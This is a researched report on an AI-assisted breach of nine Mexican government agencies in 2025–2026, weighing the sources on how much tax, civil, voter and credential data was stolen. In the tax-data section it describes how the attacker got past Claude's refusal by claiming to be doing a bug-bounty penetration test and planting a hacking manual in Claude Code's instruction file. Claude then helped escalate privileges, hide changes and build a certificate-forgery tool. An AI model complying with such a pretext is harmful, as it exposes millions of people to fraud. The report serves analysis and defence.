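# Data stolen from Mexican government agencies in the AI-assisted breach of 2025–2026, and what followed

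## The breach, the agencies and the identity numbers they hold

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the computer systems of nine Mexican public bodies and copied about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax, civil registry and voter records. The attacker did much of the work with two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most public information about the case comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company that found the attacker's files and chat logs online. Some of the bodies on Gambit's list, including the national electoral institute, deny that anyone broke in.

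*Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's full report by the security vendor SOCRadar, lists the nine agencies. Two are federal: the tax authority, SAT (Servicio de Administración Tributaria), and the electoral institute, INE (Instituto Nacional Electoral). Four are state governments: Jalisco, Michoacán, Tamaulipas and Estado de México, which borders Mexico City. The other three are Mexico City's civil registry, Mexico City's health department and the water utility of Monterrey, a large city in the north.

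### Timeline

- November 2025: The attacker set up project folders and wrote prompts in advance, before touching any live system, according to SOCRadar.
- 27 December 2025: The intrusion began. The date comes from logs on one of the attacker's servers, which another security company examined in Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026). By Gambit's account SAT was the first victim.
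- 4 January 2026: By this day the attacker had compromised six government bodies, according to Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, which draws on the attacker's leaked conversations with the AI.
- January 2026: The attacker entered the office network of Monterrey's water utility, then tried and failed to get from there into its industrial systems. The account is in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, by an industrial-security company that Gambit had asked for help.
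- Mid-February 2026: The activity ended.
- 24–25 February 2026: Gambit published a blog post about the breach (the February post). Bloomberg ran the story, which also appeared as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).
- 10 April 2026: Gambit published its full technical report (the April report). It had held the details back to give the affected bodies more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

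Accounts of the campaign's length differ. Bloomberg reported in February that it lasted about a month. The dates in the April report span about seven weeks. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives two and a half months, which fits only if it includes some of the preparation.

Gambit's count of victims also changed. The subtitle of the company's 25 February press release, Gambit Security (2026), refers to nine government institutions, but the text further down refers to "ten government bodies and one financial institution". By April the company was reporting nine victims, none of them a financial institution.

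### How Gambit found the files

Gambit's researchers discovered the breach by accident while testing new ways to observe hackers' online activity, Claims Journal reports. They came across publicly available traces of several recent attacks, and one set contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. The attacker had left the transcripts unsecured, according to daily.dev's summary of a Dark Reading article. Dragos dates the discovery to late February, but it must have happened earlier, since Anthropic had already investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved by 25 February.

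The core evidence is the attacker's working material: prompts, scripts, command logs, and files copied from the victims. The attacker did not write it for an audience, which is a reason to trust it. But part of it consists of summaries that an AI model wrote about systems it had just entered, and these summaries can be wrong about what the model found.

Gambit also had a commercial interest in the breach. The company launched publicly with $61 million in funding on the day Bloomberg's story appeared, and included the Mexican research in the same press release. Three veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, founded Gambit in 2024, according to Calcalist's *Unit 8200 veterans raise $56 million for Gambit*. Its software maps a customer's systems and backups to find what the customer could not restore after an attack. Alon Gromakov, the chief executive, told Calcalist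 that the company assumes an attacker will eventually succeed. An enormous breach with a long and expensive recovery helps sell that product, and Gambit's press release follows its account of the breach with a paragraph on the cost of recovery and the need for "resilience".

That is a reason to be careful with Gambit's totals, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the breach happened, because two other companies also examined the attacker's servers. Trend Micro had been tracking the same campaign under a different name and confirmed the match using technical traces in the later, fuller public report. Oasis Security worked from files on a server in the United States and found the same start date and the same 150 gigabytes. Neither company gives its own count of the records, so the large numbers, including the 195 million tax records in most headlines, come only from Gambit.

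### What the AI systems did

The attacker used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer, to generate and execute about 75% of the commands on the victims' machines. GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 SAT servers into 2,597 reports that the attacker used to choose the next steps. The models sometimes refused, but the attacker overcame their safeguards.

A person stayed in charge throughout. Trend Micro found that the attacker interrupted and corrected Claude whenever it went off course, and Gambit's researchers concluded that the attacker had broken into several of the victims manually, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported.

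### The attacker

None of the companies that examined the files has named the person or people behind the breach, and they do not agree on how many there were. Gambit's account has changed. Its February release referred to "an individual actor". In March, Dark Reading reported, according to VPN Central, that Gambit described a small group, probably of fewer than five people. Gambit's April report again describes a single operator, although Live Science, writing about that report, refers to "a small group of individuals". Oasis Security describes a single attacker. Trend Micro refers only to a Spanish-speaking "individual or group". The evidence probably doesn't support anything more specific, because chat logs and command histories record what someone typed, and several people can share one account and one server.

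Gambit's researchers do not believe a foreign government was involved. The company's release uses "nation-state-level" to describe the output one person got from the AI, not who that person was. The prompts were in Spanish, which is consistent with an attacker from Mexico or elsewhere in Latin America but does not prove it. Dragos compared the intrusion with the groups it tracks and found no overlap.

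The attacker wanted government identities, meaning the accounts and personal details of public employees, and kept asking Claude where else to find them. "They were trying to compromise every government identity they possibly could," Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg. Simpson thought some of the break-ins were opportunistic and that the attacker moved on to whichever agency looked promising. In the February post, Simpson suggested the purpose may have been to create fraudulent identities.

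According to Dark Reading, the breach had no obvious financial motive, and the summary on daily.dev calls the attackers "hacktivists", people who hack for a political cause. But the attackers also built an automated system for forging official tax certificates from live SAT data. Forged certificates have obvious buyers, and it is hard to see how they would serve a political cause. Nobody has reported a sale, a ransom demand or a manifesto, so the motive remains unclear.

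Two later investigations come close to naming who was responsible. CloudSEK, a security company, found another exposed server that someone had used against government and utility targets in Mexico and elsewhere in Latin America. It attributed that campaign, with medium confidence, to MexicanMafia, a group that has leaked and sold Mexican government databases since 2024. CloudSEK says explicitly that the breach Gambit reported was not attributed to the group.

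Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked the campaign that CloudSEK had described, following it into June 2026. Its table of the campaign's servers includes, for 27 February, the same internet address as the machine whose logs Oasis Security had analysed. Neither company remarks on the match. The same people may have carried on after Gambit went public. But hosting companies also reassign addresses when customers leave, so the match could be a coincidence. It is a lead for investigators, but not enough evidence to attribute the breach to MexicanMafia.

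### The agencies and the papers they issue

The civil registries, INE and SAT hold much of the paperwork people in Mexico use to prove who they are, and getting one document often requires another.

Mexico's 31 states and Mexico City each run a civil registry, which records births, marriages, divorces, adoptions and deaths. People need a birth certificate to enrol in school, get a passport or marry. A newborn also receives a CURP, the 18-character code that identifies each resident in the national population registry. Anyone who knows a person's name, date of birth, sex and state of birth can work out all but the last two characters. Schools, clinics, employers, pension funds and welfare programmes all use the CURP, so a thief with several stolen databases can use it to link records about the same person.

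Citizens can apply to INE for a voter card at 18. INE is independent of the government, runs federal elections and keeps the electoral roll, but most people deal with it because of the card. The card carries a photograph and has become Mexico's most used identity document. People show it to open a bank account, sign papers before a notary or collect a parcel. A picture of both sides is enough for many online applications.

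SAT collects federal taxes and gives each person and company a taxpayer number, the RFC. Ten of the 13 characters in a person's RFC come from their name and date of birth, and SAT assigns the other three. Employers need the RFC to pay wages, banks ask for it, and electronic invoices include those of both buyer and seller. Since 2022 the law has required adults to register even if they earn nothing, so SAT also has files on many people who pay no tax.

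The attacker's system forged tax status certificates (*constancia de situación fiscal*), which taxpayers can download from SAT. The certificate shows the holder's RFC, address and tax regime, the set of rules under which that person or company pays tax. Payslips and invoices in Mexico are electronic, and the name and postcode on them must match SAT's register, so employers, banks and business customers ask for the certificate and copy the details from it. People routinely send it by email, and it carries a code that the recipient can scan to check the data with SAT.

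Losing an e.firma is more dangerous than losing an RFC or a CURP, which only identify a person and which their employer, bank and landlord may all know. The e.firma is SAT's electronic signature, and consists of a certificate file and a private key file protected by a password. SAT issues it after checking the applicant's identity documents and taking biometric data such as fingerprints. Taxpayers use it to sign tax returns, claim refunds and conclude contracts, and it has the same legal force as a handwritten signature. Anyone who has the private key and its password can sign as the taxpayer, so taxpayers are supposed to keep both secret.

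### Access, exfiltration and publication

Headlines about the breach tend to conflate access, exfiltration and publication, which have very different consequences for the people in the records. Access means the attacker could read data on a system. Exfiltration means the attacker copied the data to their own machine. Publication means someone posted or sold the copy, so that others can use it.

According to SOCRadar's summary, the attacker copied about 13,800 of INE's voter card records, while an estimated tens of millions were accessible. Reporting the larger number as stolen would overstate the theft by a factor of a thousand or more. Neither figure is a count of records published. When Bloomberg's story appeared, it was unclear what, if anything, the attacker had done with the identities.

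Oasis Security found the copied databases unencrypted on the server it examined. If that server was as open as the one Trend Micro describes, a stranger could have copied the files even if the attacker never offered them to anyone.

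## What the recovered files show about tax data

The attacker's chat logs and command history show in detail what happened inside the systems of SAT, the tax authority, but they show less clearly how much data the attacker took.

The attacker gained access in less than an hour. They asked Claude to run a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find flaws, and claimed to be seeking a bug bounty, a reward some organisations pay for reporting flaws. But they also told Claude to delete logs and hide the command history. Claude objected that a legitimate tester has no need to hide anything, according to a transcript from Gambit quoted by Claims Journal.

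*USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026) reports that three minutes later the attacker asked Claude to add a hacking manual to its file of standing instructions, which Claude Code reads at the start of each session. Claude did so and began to help with the attack, although it still refused some requests later in the campaign. According to SOCRadar, the attacker was running commands on a live government server about 40 minutes after the first refusal.

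From there the attacker moved into SAT's internal network and obtained "domain-wide credentials", logins that work across the network. A script then collected technical details from SAT's servers, including their settings and stored passwords, and sent them to GPT-4.1 for analysis. The resulting reports were mostly about the servers, although Live Science describes this step as a way to make sense of stolen documents. The reports helped the attacker find taxpayer data, but they are not evidence of how much of it the attacker copied.

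### How many records

Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote in the April report, as quoted by Live Science, that the attacker had exfiltrated "195 million identities and detailed tax records". SOCRadar, working from the same report, lists 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory records as stolen.

Two other accounts of the April report, Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) and Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, say only that the attacker "accessed" the 195 million records. This is probably loose wording, since Expert Insights refers to the "theft" of 195 million records a few paragraphs earlier. Bloomberg was more guarded in February, reporting the theft of "documents related to 195 million taxpayer records", which could be a full copy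 of the records, a sample, or a description of the database.

So Gambit's position is that the attacker copied the records. None of these accounts explains how Gambit counted them. Its researchers may have counted rows in the copied files. If they instead took the total from the output of a database command, or from a summary that one of the AI models wrote, 195 million would be the number of records in SAT's database, and the attacker could have copied fewer.

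If all 150 gigabytes of stolen data had come from SAT, the 195 million records would average about 770 bytes each, or roughly 770 characters of plain text. The real average is lower because the haul also includes other agencies' files. That is still enough for a name, an RFC, a CURP, an address and a line or two about taxes, but not for years of tax returns. Compression could make room for several times as much text. The haul could therefore contain SAT's complete basic register, but not everything SAT holds on its taxpayers. Sela's "detailed tax records" must either be quite short or cover far fewer than 195 million taxpayers.

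The total is also larger than Mexico's population, partly because it includes companies. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, published by Mexico Business News, describes it as covering "individuals and entities".

The 52 million directory entries are harder to interpret. SAT employs only tens of thousands of people, so most of the entries must describe taxpayers. In computing, a directory is often the database that a system checks when someone logs in. If that is the meaning here, the entries could be accounts on SAT's website, perhaps with email addresses and scrambled passwords. But they could equally be a plain list of contact details, which would put the people listed at less risk than stolen logins would.

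### What a record contains

The forged tax certificates are the best evidence of which fields the attacker could read. The attacker filled them in with real data from SAT's systems, and so must have been able to read at least the main fields on a certificate (name, RFC, CURP, address and tax regime) for any taxpayer the forgery tool could look up.

The evidence for other fields is thinner. Miranda lists email addresses, telephone numbers, biometrics and e.firma private keys among the data that the attacker used Claude to "pursue", which leaves open whether the attacker got them. The same list includes RFCs, which the attacker certainly did get. UpGuard's *Multiple Mexican Government Agencies Data Breach* lists names, addresses, RFCs and CURPs as stolen, but its list covers the whole breach, including voter registration details and employees' logins, and doesn't show which fields came from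 SAT.

Biometrics would be the most serious loss after the e.firma keys, because people can't change their fingerprints. SAT collects biometrics when it issues an e.firma, but none of the accounts of the April report lists them among the stolen data. The 150 gigabytes taken also couldn't hold biometrics for as many people as the headlines claimed were affected. A small photograph of a face takes up about 20 kilobytes, so 150 gigabytes could hold at most 7.5 million photographs and nothing else. The stolen data could still include biometrics for a smaller number of people.

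| SAT data | What the accounts report | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 195 million taxpayer records | Exfiltrated (Gambit); accessed (Expert Insights, Hackread) | Copied, according to Gambit, but nobody has confirmed that the copy is complete |
| 52 million directory entries | Taken (SOCRadar) | Copied, according to SOCRadar's summary; contents unclear |
| Name, RFC, CURP, address, tax regime | Real data on forged certificates | Live querying; probably also in the copied records |
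| Email addresses and telephone numbers | Sought (Miranda) | Access is likely; copying is uncertain |
| Biometrics | Sought (Miranda) | No report that the attacker obtained any |
| e.firma private keys | Sought (Miranda) | No report that the attacker obtained any |

### The e.firma keys

There is no evidence that the attacker obtained taxpayers' private keys. Neither Sela's list of the stolen data, as Live Science quotes it, nor SOCRadar's table includes them. Their theft would have been more alarming than anything else in the breach, and Gambit would have had strong reason to publicise it, so their absence from both lists is fairly good evidence that the attacker did not get them in bulk.

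The design of the e.firma also makes a mass theft from SAT less likely. The taxpayer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a linked public key. SAT issues a certificate that ties the public key to the taxpayer's name, and the taxpayer is supposed to keep the only copy of the private key. Someone who copied SAT's entire database of certificates would have millions of public keys but could not sign with them.

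This doesn't rule out the loss of a few key files. People leave them in shared folders and email attachments, and an intruder with access to hundreds of servers may have found some. The intruder would still have needed each file's password to use it.

Some of the confusion may come from the word "keys". The attacker's script collected SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to servers. These can let an intruder back into SAT's servers, but nobody can use them to sign a taxpayer's return.

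### The lookup service

With access to SAT's databases, the attacker asked Claude for a tool to search them. The request began "Make a Python or something like that", which Miranda takes as a sign that the attacker knew little about programming. Claude wrote a small web application that let users look up a taxpayer's details in the databases.

According to SOCRadar, the service combined results from several government data sources in real time. It is unclear whether all of those sources belonged to SAT. The service was an API, which lets one program request data from another, so the attacker could connect other tools to it instead of typing each search by hand.

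A live lookup returns current data, so it would show an address that someone had changed the day before, while a copied file starts to go out of date as soon as the attacker makes it. But a lookup works only while the attacker has access. SAT could shut the service down by closing the attacker's way in, but it cannot recall a copied file.

The service is strong evidence that the attacker could look up individual taxpayers, but not that the attacker copied all 195 million records. Someone with a complete copy would have had less need for the service. They could still have wanted it, though, because a copy goes out of date and the certificates had to match SAT's current register to be convincing.

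### The forged certificates

The attacker then used the lookup service to build a forgery tool, a script that put a taxpayer's details from the service into a document that looked like SAT's tax status certificate. Expert Insights calls the forgeries "tax compliance certificates", but Miranda identifies them as tax status certificates. In Mexico, the Expert Insights term suggests a different document, the compliance opinion, which shows whether a taxpayer is up to date with returns and payments.

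A taxpayer normally has to log in to SAT's website to download a genuine certificate. With the forgery tool, the attacker could forge a certificate for someone else without that person's password. Neither Miranda nor SOCRadar says how many certificates the attacker made, or whether anyone used one.

The attacker could not reproduce the digital seal, a long string of characters printed on each genuine certificate. SAT generates the seal from a line of text that identifies the certificate, using a secret key that only SAT should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the seal and the text belong together, but working out the secret key from the public one is impractical. A seal copied from another certificate would fail this check because it matches only that certificate's text. The attacker had the data that goes on a certificate and logins that worked across the network,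 but apparently could not get SAT's secret key.

A person can't tell an invalid seal from a valid one by looking at it. Employers and banks rarely test the seal itself, and SAT tells people to use the QR code printed on the certificate instead. SAT called this the only safe way to confirm that a certificate is authentic, in a warning about attempted fraud that the business newspaper El Cronista reported. The recipient scans the code, checks that it opens a page on SAT's own website, and compares the details there with those on the certificate. Checking the web address is necessary because a forger can print a code that leads to an imitation of SAT's site. SAT has also posted instructions on its X account, according to another El Cronista article.

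The check is good at catching invented or altered details, but it is less useful against a certificate filled with someone's real data, because those details match SAT's register. It is unclear whether the attacker's forgeries carried a working code. Even a successful scan confirms only that the taxpayer exists and that the details are right, so the recipient still has to check that the sender is that taxpayer.

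Many recipients don't scan the code, and a clerk just copies the details into a payroll or invoicing system. This catches some forgeries by accident, when SAT rejects a payslip or invoice that doesn't match its register. A forger who guesses the postcode is likely to fail here, but one who has SAT's own data would pass, and the clerk would have no reason to look at the certificate again.

Companies also ask for the certificate more often than they should. According to *Mexico*, a note by the law firm Garrigues, SAT has said that nobody may demand one as a condition for issuing an invoice or paying wages, and that those who do may face penalties. If employers followed that rule, forged certificates would have fewer uses, and fewer real ones would be kept in company inboxes, where they could be stolen.

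### What an attacker's files can prove

Claims about stolen Mexican government data are common, and the evidence for them is often weak. In January 2026, while Gambit's attacker was still active, SAT denied a separate claim that someone had used stolen authentication tokens to query its database directly. The stolen data allegedly included exact salaries and bank accounts. *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach*, published by Mexico Business News, reports that those making the claim offered as evidence invoices that passed the check on SAT's public website. SAT answered that the check is open to everyone by design. A successful check proves that an invoice is real, but not that it was stolen, because anyone who had received the invoice from a supplier could run the same check.

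Gambit's evidence is much better than that. Its researchers recovered more than 400 attack scripts and the logs of 1,088 prompts and the 5,317 commands that followed from them, according to the passage of the April report that Hackread quotes. An investigator can compare a command with its output to see what the attacker asked for and what the system returned. If a search returned a taxpayer's address, the attacker saw it. The scripts also show what the attacker was able to build, regardless of any later claims by the attacker. Faking thousands of consistent commands and replies would also take a lot of work.

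Proving that the attacker copied every row is harder. A log may show that a download began but not that it finished, and a script that could export a whole table may have run on only part of it. The best test would be to count the unique rows in the recovered files. Comparing a sample with SAT's register would show whether the rows are genuine.

SAT could settle part of the question, because its records may show how much data left its network and when. But those records may have gaps. Hackread reports that the manual the attacker gave Claude included instructions for automatically deleting history files, and SOCRadar describes a case in which the attacker reset a file's timestamps to make a change harder to notice.

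The recovered files give the least evidence about who else has the data. They come from the servers that researchers found, and the attacker may have kept copies elsewhere or passed them on without leaving a trace on those servers. Strangers may also have downloaded the files while they were exposed. The attacker's script also sent some of SAT's passwords and server keys to OpenAI for analysis by GPT-4.1.

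Researchers learned this only because the attacker was careless, and a more careful one could have copied the same tax records without leaving anything for Gambit to find. Unit 42 found the same carelessness in the later campaign it tracked, where the attackers left their prompts and scripts exposed. It considers such mistakes the most reliable way to follow less experienced attackers.

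## What the recovered files show about civil, property, health and voter records and government credentials

Gambit has described the break-in at SAT in the most detail. For the other eight bodies, the public accounts of the recovered files often give only a count and a few words about the type of data, and for two of the eight they give no count.

### The list of affected bodies

Gambit Security's February post, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), gives a total of nine, which Gambit kept in April. Early coverage used the press release's larger total of ten government bodies and a financial institution. Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (2026) repeats that total. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* also gives ten bodies, but counts the financial institution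 as one of them. Later coverage, such as Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), gives nine.

The names of the affected bodies are more useful than the totals. In February, Claims Journal named eight of the nine bodies that SOCRadar lists from the April report. *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* (Apostol, 2026) added the ninth, Mexico City's health department. SOCRadar's list therefore includes every body named in the early coverage and leaves out only an unnamed tenth body and an unnamed financial institution.

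Gambit doesn't explain the change in any of these accounts. It may have merged two entries or withdrawn a claim it could not support, and a private bank would not belong on a list of government agencies anyway. The total also depends on what counts as one body. Gambit counts Jalisco once, although the attacker planted software in 20 of the state's agencies.

SOCRadar's list has a column headed "What Was Taken", but some of its entries describe systems that the attacker broke into, not data, so the heading alone is weak evidence of copying. In the table below, "copied" means that Gambit's post or SOCRadar specifically describes the theft of that kind of data. "Probably copied" means only that SOCRadar lists the data under that heading.

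| Body | Type of data | Count | Accessed or copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Taxpayer records | 195 million | Copied |
| Mexico City civil registry | Births, marriages, deaths and other civil records | About 220 million | Copied |
| Mexico City civil registry | Judicial records | Hundreds | Probably copied |
| Estado de México | Vehicle records | 15.5 million | Copied |
| Estado de México | Property owner records | 3.6 million | Copied |
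| Estado de México | Population registry entries | Millions | Probably copied |
| Michoacán | Property records | 2.28 million | Copied |
| Jalisco | Patient records | 50,000 | Copied |
| Jalisco | Records of domestic violence victims | 17,000 | Probably copied |
| INE | Voter card records | 13,800 | Copied |
| INE | Other voter data | Tens of millions (estimate) | Accessible, with no report of copying |
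| Monterrey water utility | Procurement records and suppliers' bids | 3,500 and 5,000 | Copied |
| Tamaulipas | Login system for the state's network | None given | Accessed |
| Mexico City health department | Email server | None given | Accessed |

### Mexico City's civil registry

The best figure for the civil registry is about 220 million records. SOCRadar and Hackread both give it, based on the April report. Live Science quotes Eyal Sela giving a much smaller figure of "295 civil records (births, deaths, marriages, etc.)".

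The figure of 295 birth and marriage records is almost certainly missing an "M" for million, since it is listed between 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property owner records. The whole sentence, including the bare "295", was already in Gambit's February post, so the mistake did not start with Live Science. Live Science attributes the sentence to the April report, so either Gambit reused it there or the reporter took it from the February post.

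With the "M" restored, the February figure is 295 million, which is still 75 million more than the April figure. Gambit may have removed duplicates or corrected an early estimate. The February figure may also have covered more than one body, since the post doesn't link it to Mexico City, and population registry entries were also stolen from Estado de México. The April figure is better because it is later and refers to a named registry.

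A count of 220 million is still surprisingly high for a city of about nine million people. The count is high partly because a civil registry keeps records of the dead, and one person can appear in a birth record, a marriage record and the birth records of several children. *Mexico, Distrito Federal, Civil Registration, 1832-2006*, a FamilySearch genealogical collection, has records from the city going back to the 19th century, and the government began requiring people to register births, marriages and deaths in 1859. But the city has probably not had enough of these events since then to fill 220 million records. The database may use several rows for each certificate. Mexican registries can also issue copies of birth certificates from other states, so the attacker may have reached records from outside Mexico City.

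The amount of data stolen gives a rough idea of what a civil record could contain. The larger counts in the table and SAT's 52 million directory entries add up to about 490 million records, so 150 gigabytes allows around 300 characters per record. That is enough for a birth record in text form, with the child's name, the date and place of birth and the parents' names, but not for a scanned certificate. If the attacker did copy all 220 million records, they were probably text, although the stolen data could include scans of a small number of certificates.

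Hackread reports that the attacker took over the registry's data by planting a secret key through a scheduled task file. SOCRadar describes what is probably the same episode in more detail, without naming the victim. Many servers have a crontab, a file that lists commands to run at set times, often as "root", the account with full control of the machine. Claude found a crontab that the attacker's more limited account could change, and suggested several ways to use it. It then altered a script that the server ran on schedule and reset the file's timestamps to hide the change. The next time the server ran the script, it carried out the attacker's commands as root.

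SOCRadar also lists hundreds of judicial records from the registry but doesn't explain what they are. Mexican courts send registries their rulings on divorces, adoptions and corrections to a person's name or date of birth, so the records may be such rulings. If so, they could be more sensitive than a birth certificate, because an adoption ruling can reveal something the adopted person doesn't know.

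### Vehicles and property

The 15.5 million vehicle records came from Estado de México. They are the only records outside SAT for which Gambit lists the fields: licence plates, names, taxpayer numbers (RFCs) and addresses. Each record therefore links a publicly visible plate to its owner's address. If the owner is a person rather than a company, the RFC also contains their date of birth.

SOCRadar attributes the 3.6 million property owner records to Estado de México and the 2.28 million property records to Michoacán. Gambit's post and Live Science don't give a location for either figure. The two figures can't be added to get a meaningful total, because the first seems to count owners and the second properties.

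It is also unclear what kind of property records these were. Mexican states keep a public property registry, which records each property's legal owner and any mortgage on it. States and municipalities also keep a land register for tax purposes, the *catastro*, which records each property's location, size and taxable value. Much of the property registry is open to the public by design, at least to someone who asks about one property at a time. A thief with a bulk copy could search it by name, or sort it by value if it includes the tax data.

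The vehicle and property counts did not change between the February post and the April report. VPN Central, relaying a March article in Dark Reading, also gives more than 2.2 million property records. All of these figures come from Gambit, so they don't independently confirm one another. But the unchanged counts suggest that Gambit had counted these files early and, unlike with the civil records, found no reason to revise the result.

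SOCRadar's list is vaguest about the "millions of population registry entries" from Estado de México, giving neither an exact number nor the name of the system. "Population registry" usually means the national registry behind the CURP, so the attacker may have found a copy that the state keeps for its own services. The entries could cover only residents of the state, or people elsewhere too.

### Jalisco's health and domestic violence records

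The attacker went deeper into Jalisco's systems than into any other state's. Citing Gambit's findings, Portnox, which sells network access control software, reports that the attacker had administrative control of 37 of the state's 38 database servers.

These were probably virtual servers. Organisations often run many virtual servers on a small group of physical machines and manage them from a central console. Jalisco had a group of 13 machines running Nutanix software, and the attacker controlled both of its management consoles. An administrator at such a console can copy a virtual server's entire disk without knowing the password to the database on it. Encryption within the database would protect the data, but none of these accounts mentions any.

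Hackread describes the 37 servers as containing health records and data on victims of domestic violence, but most of them probably held other data, since a state government also needs databases for payroll, schools, licences and taxes. SOCRadar counts 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, far fewer than the attacker's access would suggest in a state of more than eight million people. The attacker may have copied only a few tables, or Gambit may have recovered only some of what the attacker copied. Either way, the counts cover only the Jalisco data that Gambit could identify, and the servers almost certainly held much more.

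The accounts do not list what was in these records. A patient record could be anything from an appointment to a full medical history. A file on a victim of domestic violence would normally include her name and a way to reach her, and perhaps her children's names, the name of the person she reported, and her address, which is all an abuser would need to find her. The 17,000 records may describe fewer than 17,000 people, since a victim who asks for help several times can have several files.

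The attacker also installed rootkits across 20 of Jalisco's agencies. A rootkit is software that hides in a computer's operating system and keeps access open for the intruder. Administrators often have to rebuild an infected machine to be sure it is clean, because a rootkit can evade detection tools. Jalisco denied any breach and said only federal networks were affected.

For Mexico City's health department, SOCRadar reports only that the attacker exploited its Zimbra email server. None of these accounts reports that the attacker copied the mailboxes or gives a number of patients, though staff may well have emailed each other test results or patient lists, which an intruder on the server could have read. All the patient records with a count come from Jalisco.

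### Voter information

Gambit's February post does not mention voter data, although the first headlines featured it prominently. The post lists tax, vehicle, civil and property records, and otherwise refers only to "more sensitive information". The claim that the attacker stole voter records comes from Bloomberg's story, which cited Gambit's researchers and gave no number. SC Media called the records "voter lists", which implies much more data than Gambit later reported.

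SOCRadar lists 13,800 voter card records as copied. These records describe individual identity cards. They are separate from INE's electoral roll, a database of registered citizens that the institute uses to produce voter lists for polling stations and political parties. According to Botcrawl, a website that covers data leaks, the card shows the holder's name, photograph, address, date of birth, signature and CURP, along with an identification number and machine-readable codes. SOCRadar doesn't specify whether the copied records were pictures of cards or only the text on them.

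The estimate that tens of millions of records were accessible is hard to assess because SOCRadar gives no basis for it. Like the SAT total, it could come from a database command or from an AI-written summary. If it is correct, the attacker could have read a large part of INE's roll, which lists roughly 100 million people.

It is also uncertain whether the data came from INE. SOCRadar lists the records under INE's name, and Gambit had the attacker's command logs, which should show which server each file came from. This is reasonable evidence, but the logs are not public, and INE has said it found no unauthorised access.

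Both could be partly right. In December 2025, INE responded to a different claim, that someone using the name Sc0rp10n was selling access to its internal network. Particle News' *INE denies new hack after claims Sc0rp10n is selling internal access* reports that officials described the voter registry as isolated and saw no sign that it had been compromised. An intruder could have entered another INE system, such as an office server holding scans of cards, without reaching the registry. That would explain a haul of 13,800 records but not access to tens of millions, and it would still contradict INE's broader denial.

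The records could also have come from a copy held by another body. INE gives political parties copies of the voter list, and one of these caused a much larger exposure in 2016. Chris Vickery, a security researcher, found a Mexican voter database on an Amazon server that required no password. IBTimes UK's *Mexico election leak* reported that it held 93.4 million records with names, home addresses and identity numbers, and that the party Movimiento Ciudadano hinted that it was responsible. Scientific American's *Mexico's Entire Voter Database Made Accessible on the Internet* reported that Mexican officials put the number of voters at 87 million. INE then restricted what it gives to parties. *Following massive data leak, Mexico restricts information on voter lists* (2016) mentions postal addresses and the OCR number, a machine-readable number printed on the card.

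Copies of the cards are even more widespread, because so many organisations ask for one and keep a scan. In December 2025 Sc0rp10n also claimed to have stolen data from another party, the PRI, as Apostol reported in *PRI Data Breach Exposes Voter IDs*. Botcrawl describes the alleged haul as about 1.35 million card records, with pictures of both sides. If the seller's claim is true, that is almost a hundred times as many cards as Gambit reports from INE. State governments collect scans too, so the attacker could have found voter cards in Jalisco or Estado de México without accessing INE's systems.

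Identifying the server where the attacker found the 13,800 records requires the logs, because a picture of a voter card looks the same on INE's server as on any other.

### Government credentials

Credentials are the least precisely counted part of the stolen data. SOCRadar reports thousands of employee credentials from Mexico City's civil registry and 2,000 user accounts with passwords from Michoacán, but gives no number for SAT's domain-wide credentials. There is no overall total. At least a few thousand credentials were stolen, and the real number could be many times higher because of what happened in Tamaulipas.

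There the attacker compromised Active Directory, Microsoft's system for storing employees' accounts and checking their logins. An intruder with full control of it can reset any employee's password, create new accounts, and copy the stored passwords of everyone on the network in scrambled form. SOCRadar doesn't specify how much control the attacker had or whether they copied anything. But a state government has tens of thousands of employees, so one copy could contain more credentials than all the other counts combined.

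The attacker used several kinds of credential, and agencies have to cancel each in a different way. Portnox describes how the attacker used the first three in the table. The attacker's script collected the SSH keys from SAT.

| Credential | How the attacker used it | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|
| Readable password | Found it in a settings file and opened a cloud database | Changing the password everywhere it works |
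| Scrambled password (hash) | Worked out the original and tried it on nearby servers | Changing the password everywhere it works |
| Kerberos ticket, a temporary pass that Active Directory issues after a login | Tested it on the servers that control logins | It normally expires within hours |
| SSH key | Collected keys from servers; no account describes their use | Removing the matching public key from every server that accepts it |

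The Michoacán passwords were in plain text, a serious mistake by whoever built the system. A website can instead store a hash of each password, which is the output of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, and repeat the calculation at each login. A thief who steals hashes has to guess passwords and compare their hashes with the stolen ones, which works on weak passwords but can take far too long on strong ones. The thief who took Michoacán's list could use every password immediately. It is unclear whether the 2,000 accounts belonged to employees or to members of the public.

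People also reuse passwords, so a password from one agency may open an account at another. AI made this quicker to test. VPN Central relays an example from Dark Reading in which the attacker had an AI system check a set of stolen credentials. The system then listed the identities it could find and tried other ways into the network.

A stolen credential keeps working after the intrusion because a server checks the credential and not the person using it. If an attacker gets in through a flaw in a website and finds an administrator's password, the attacker can still log in with it after the agency fixes the flaw. The login looks like the administrator's normal work, so security software may not raise an alarm. If the attacker sells the password, the buyer can also log in without knowing about the flaw. The password works until someone changes it, closes the account or blocks access some other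 way.

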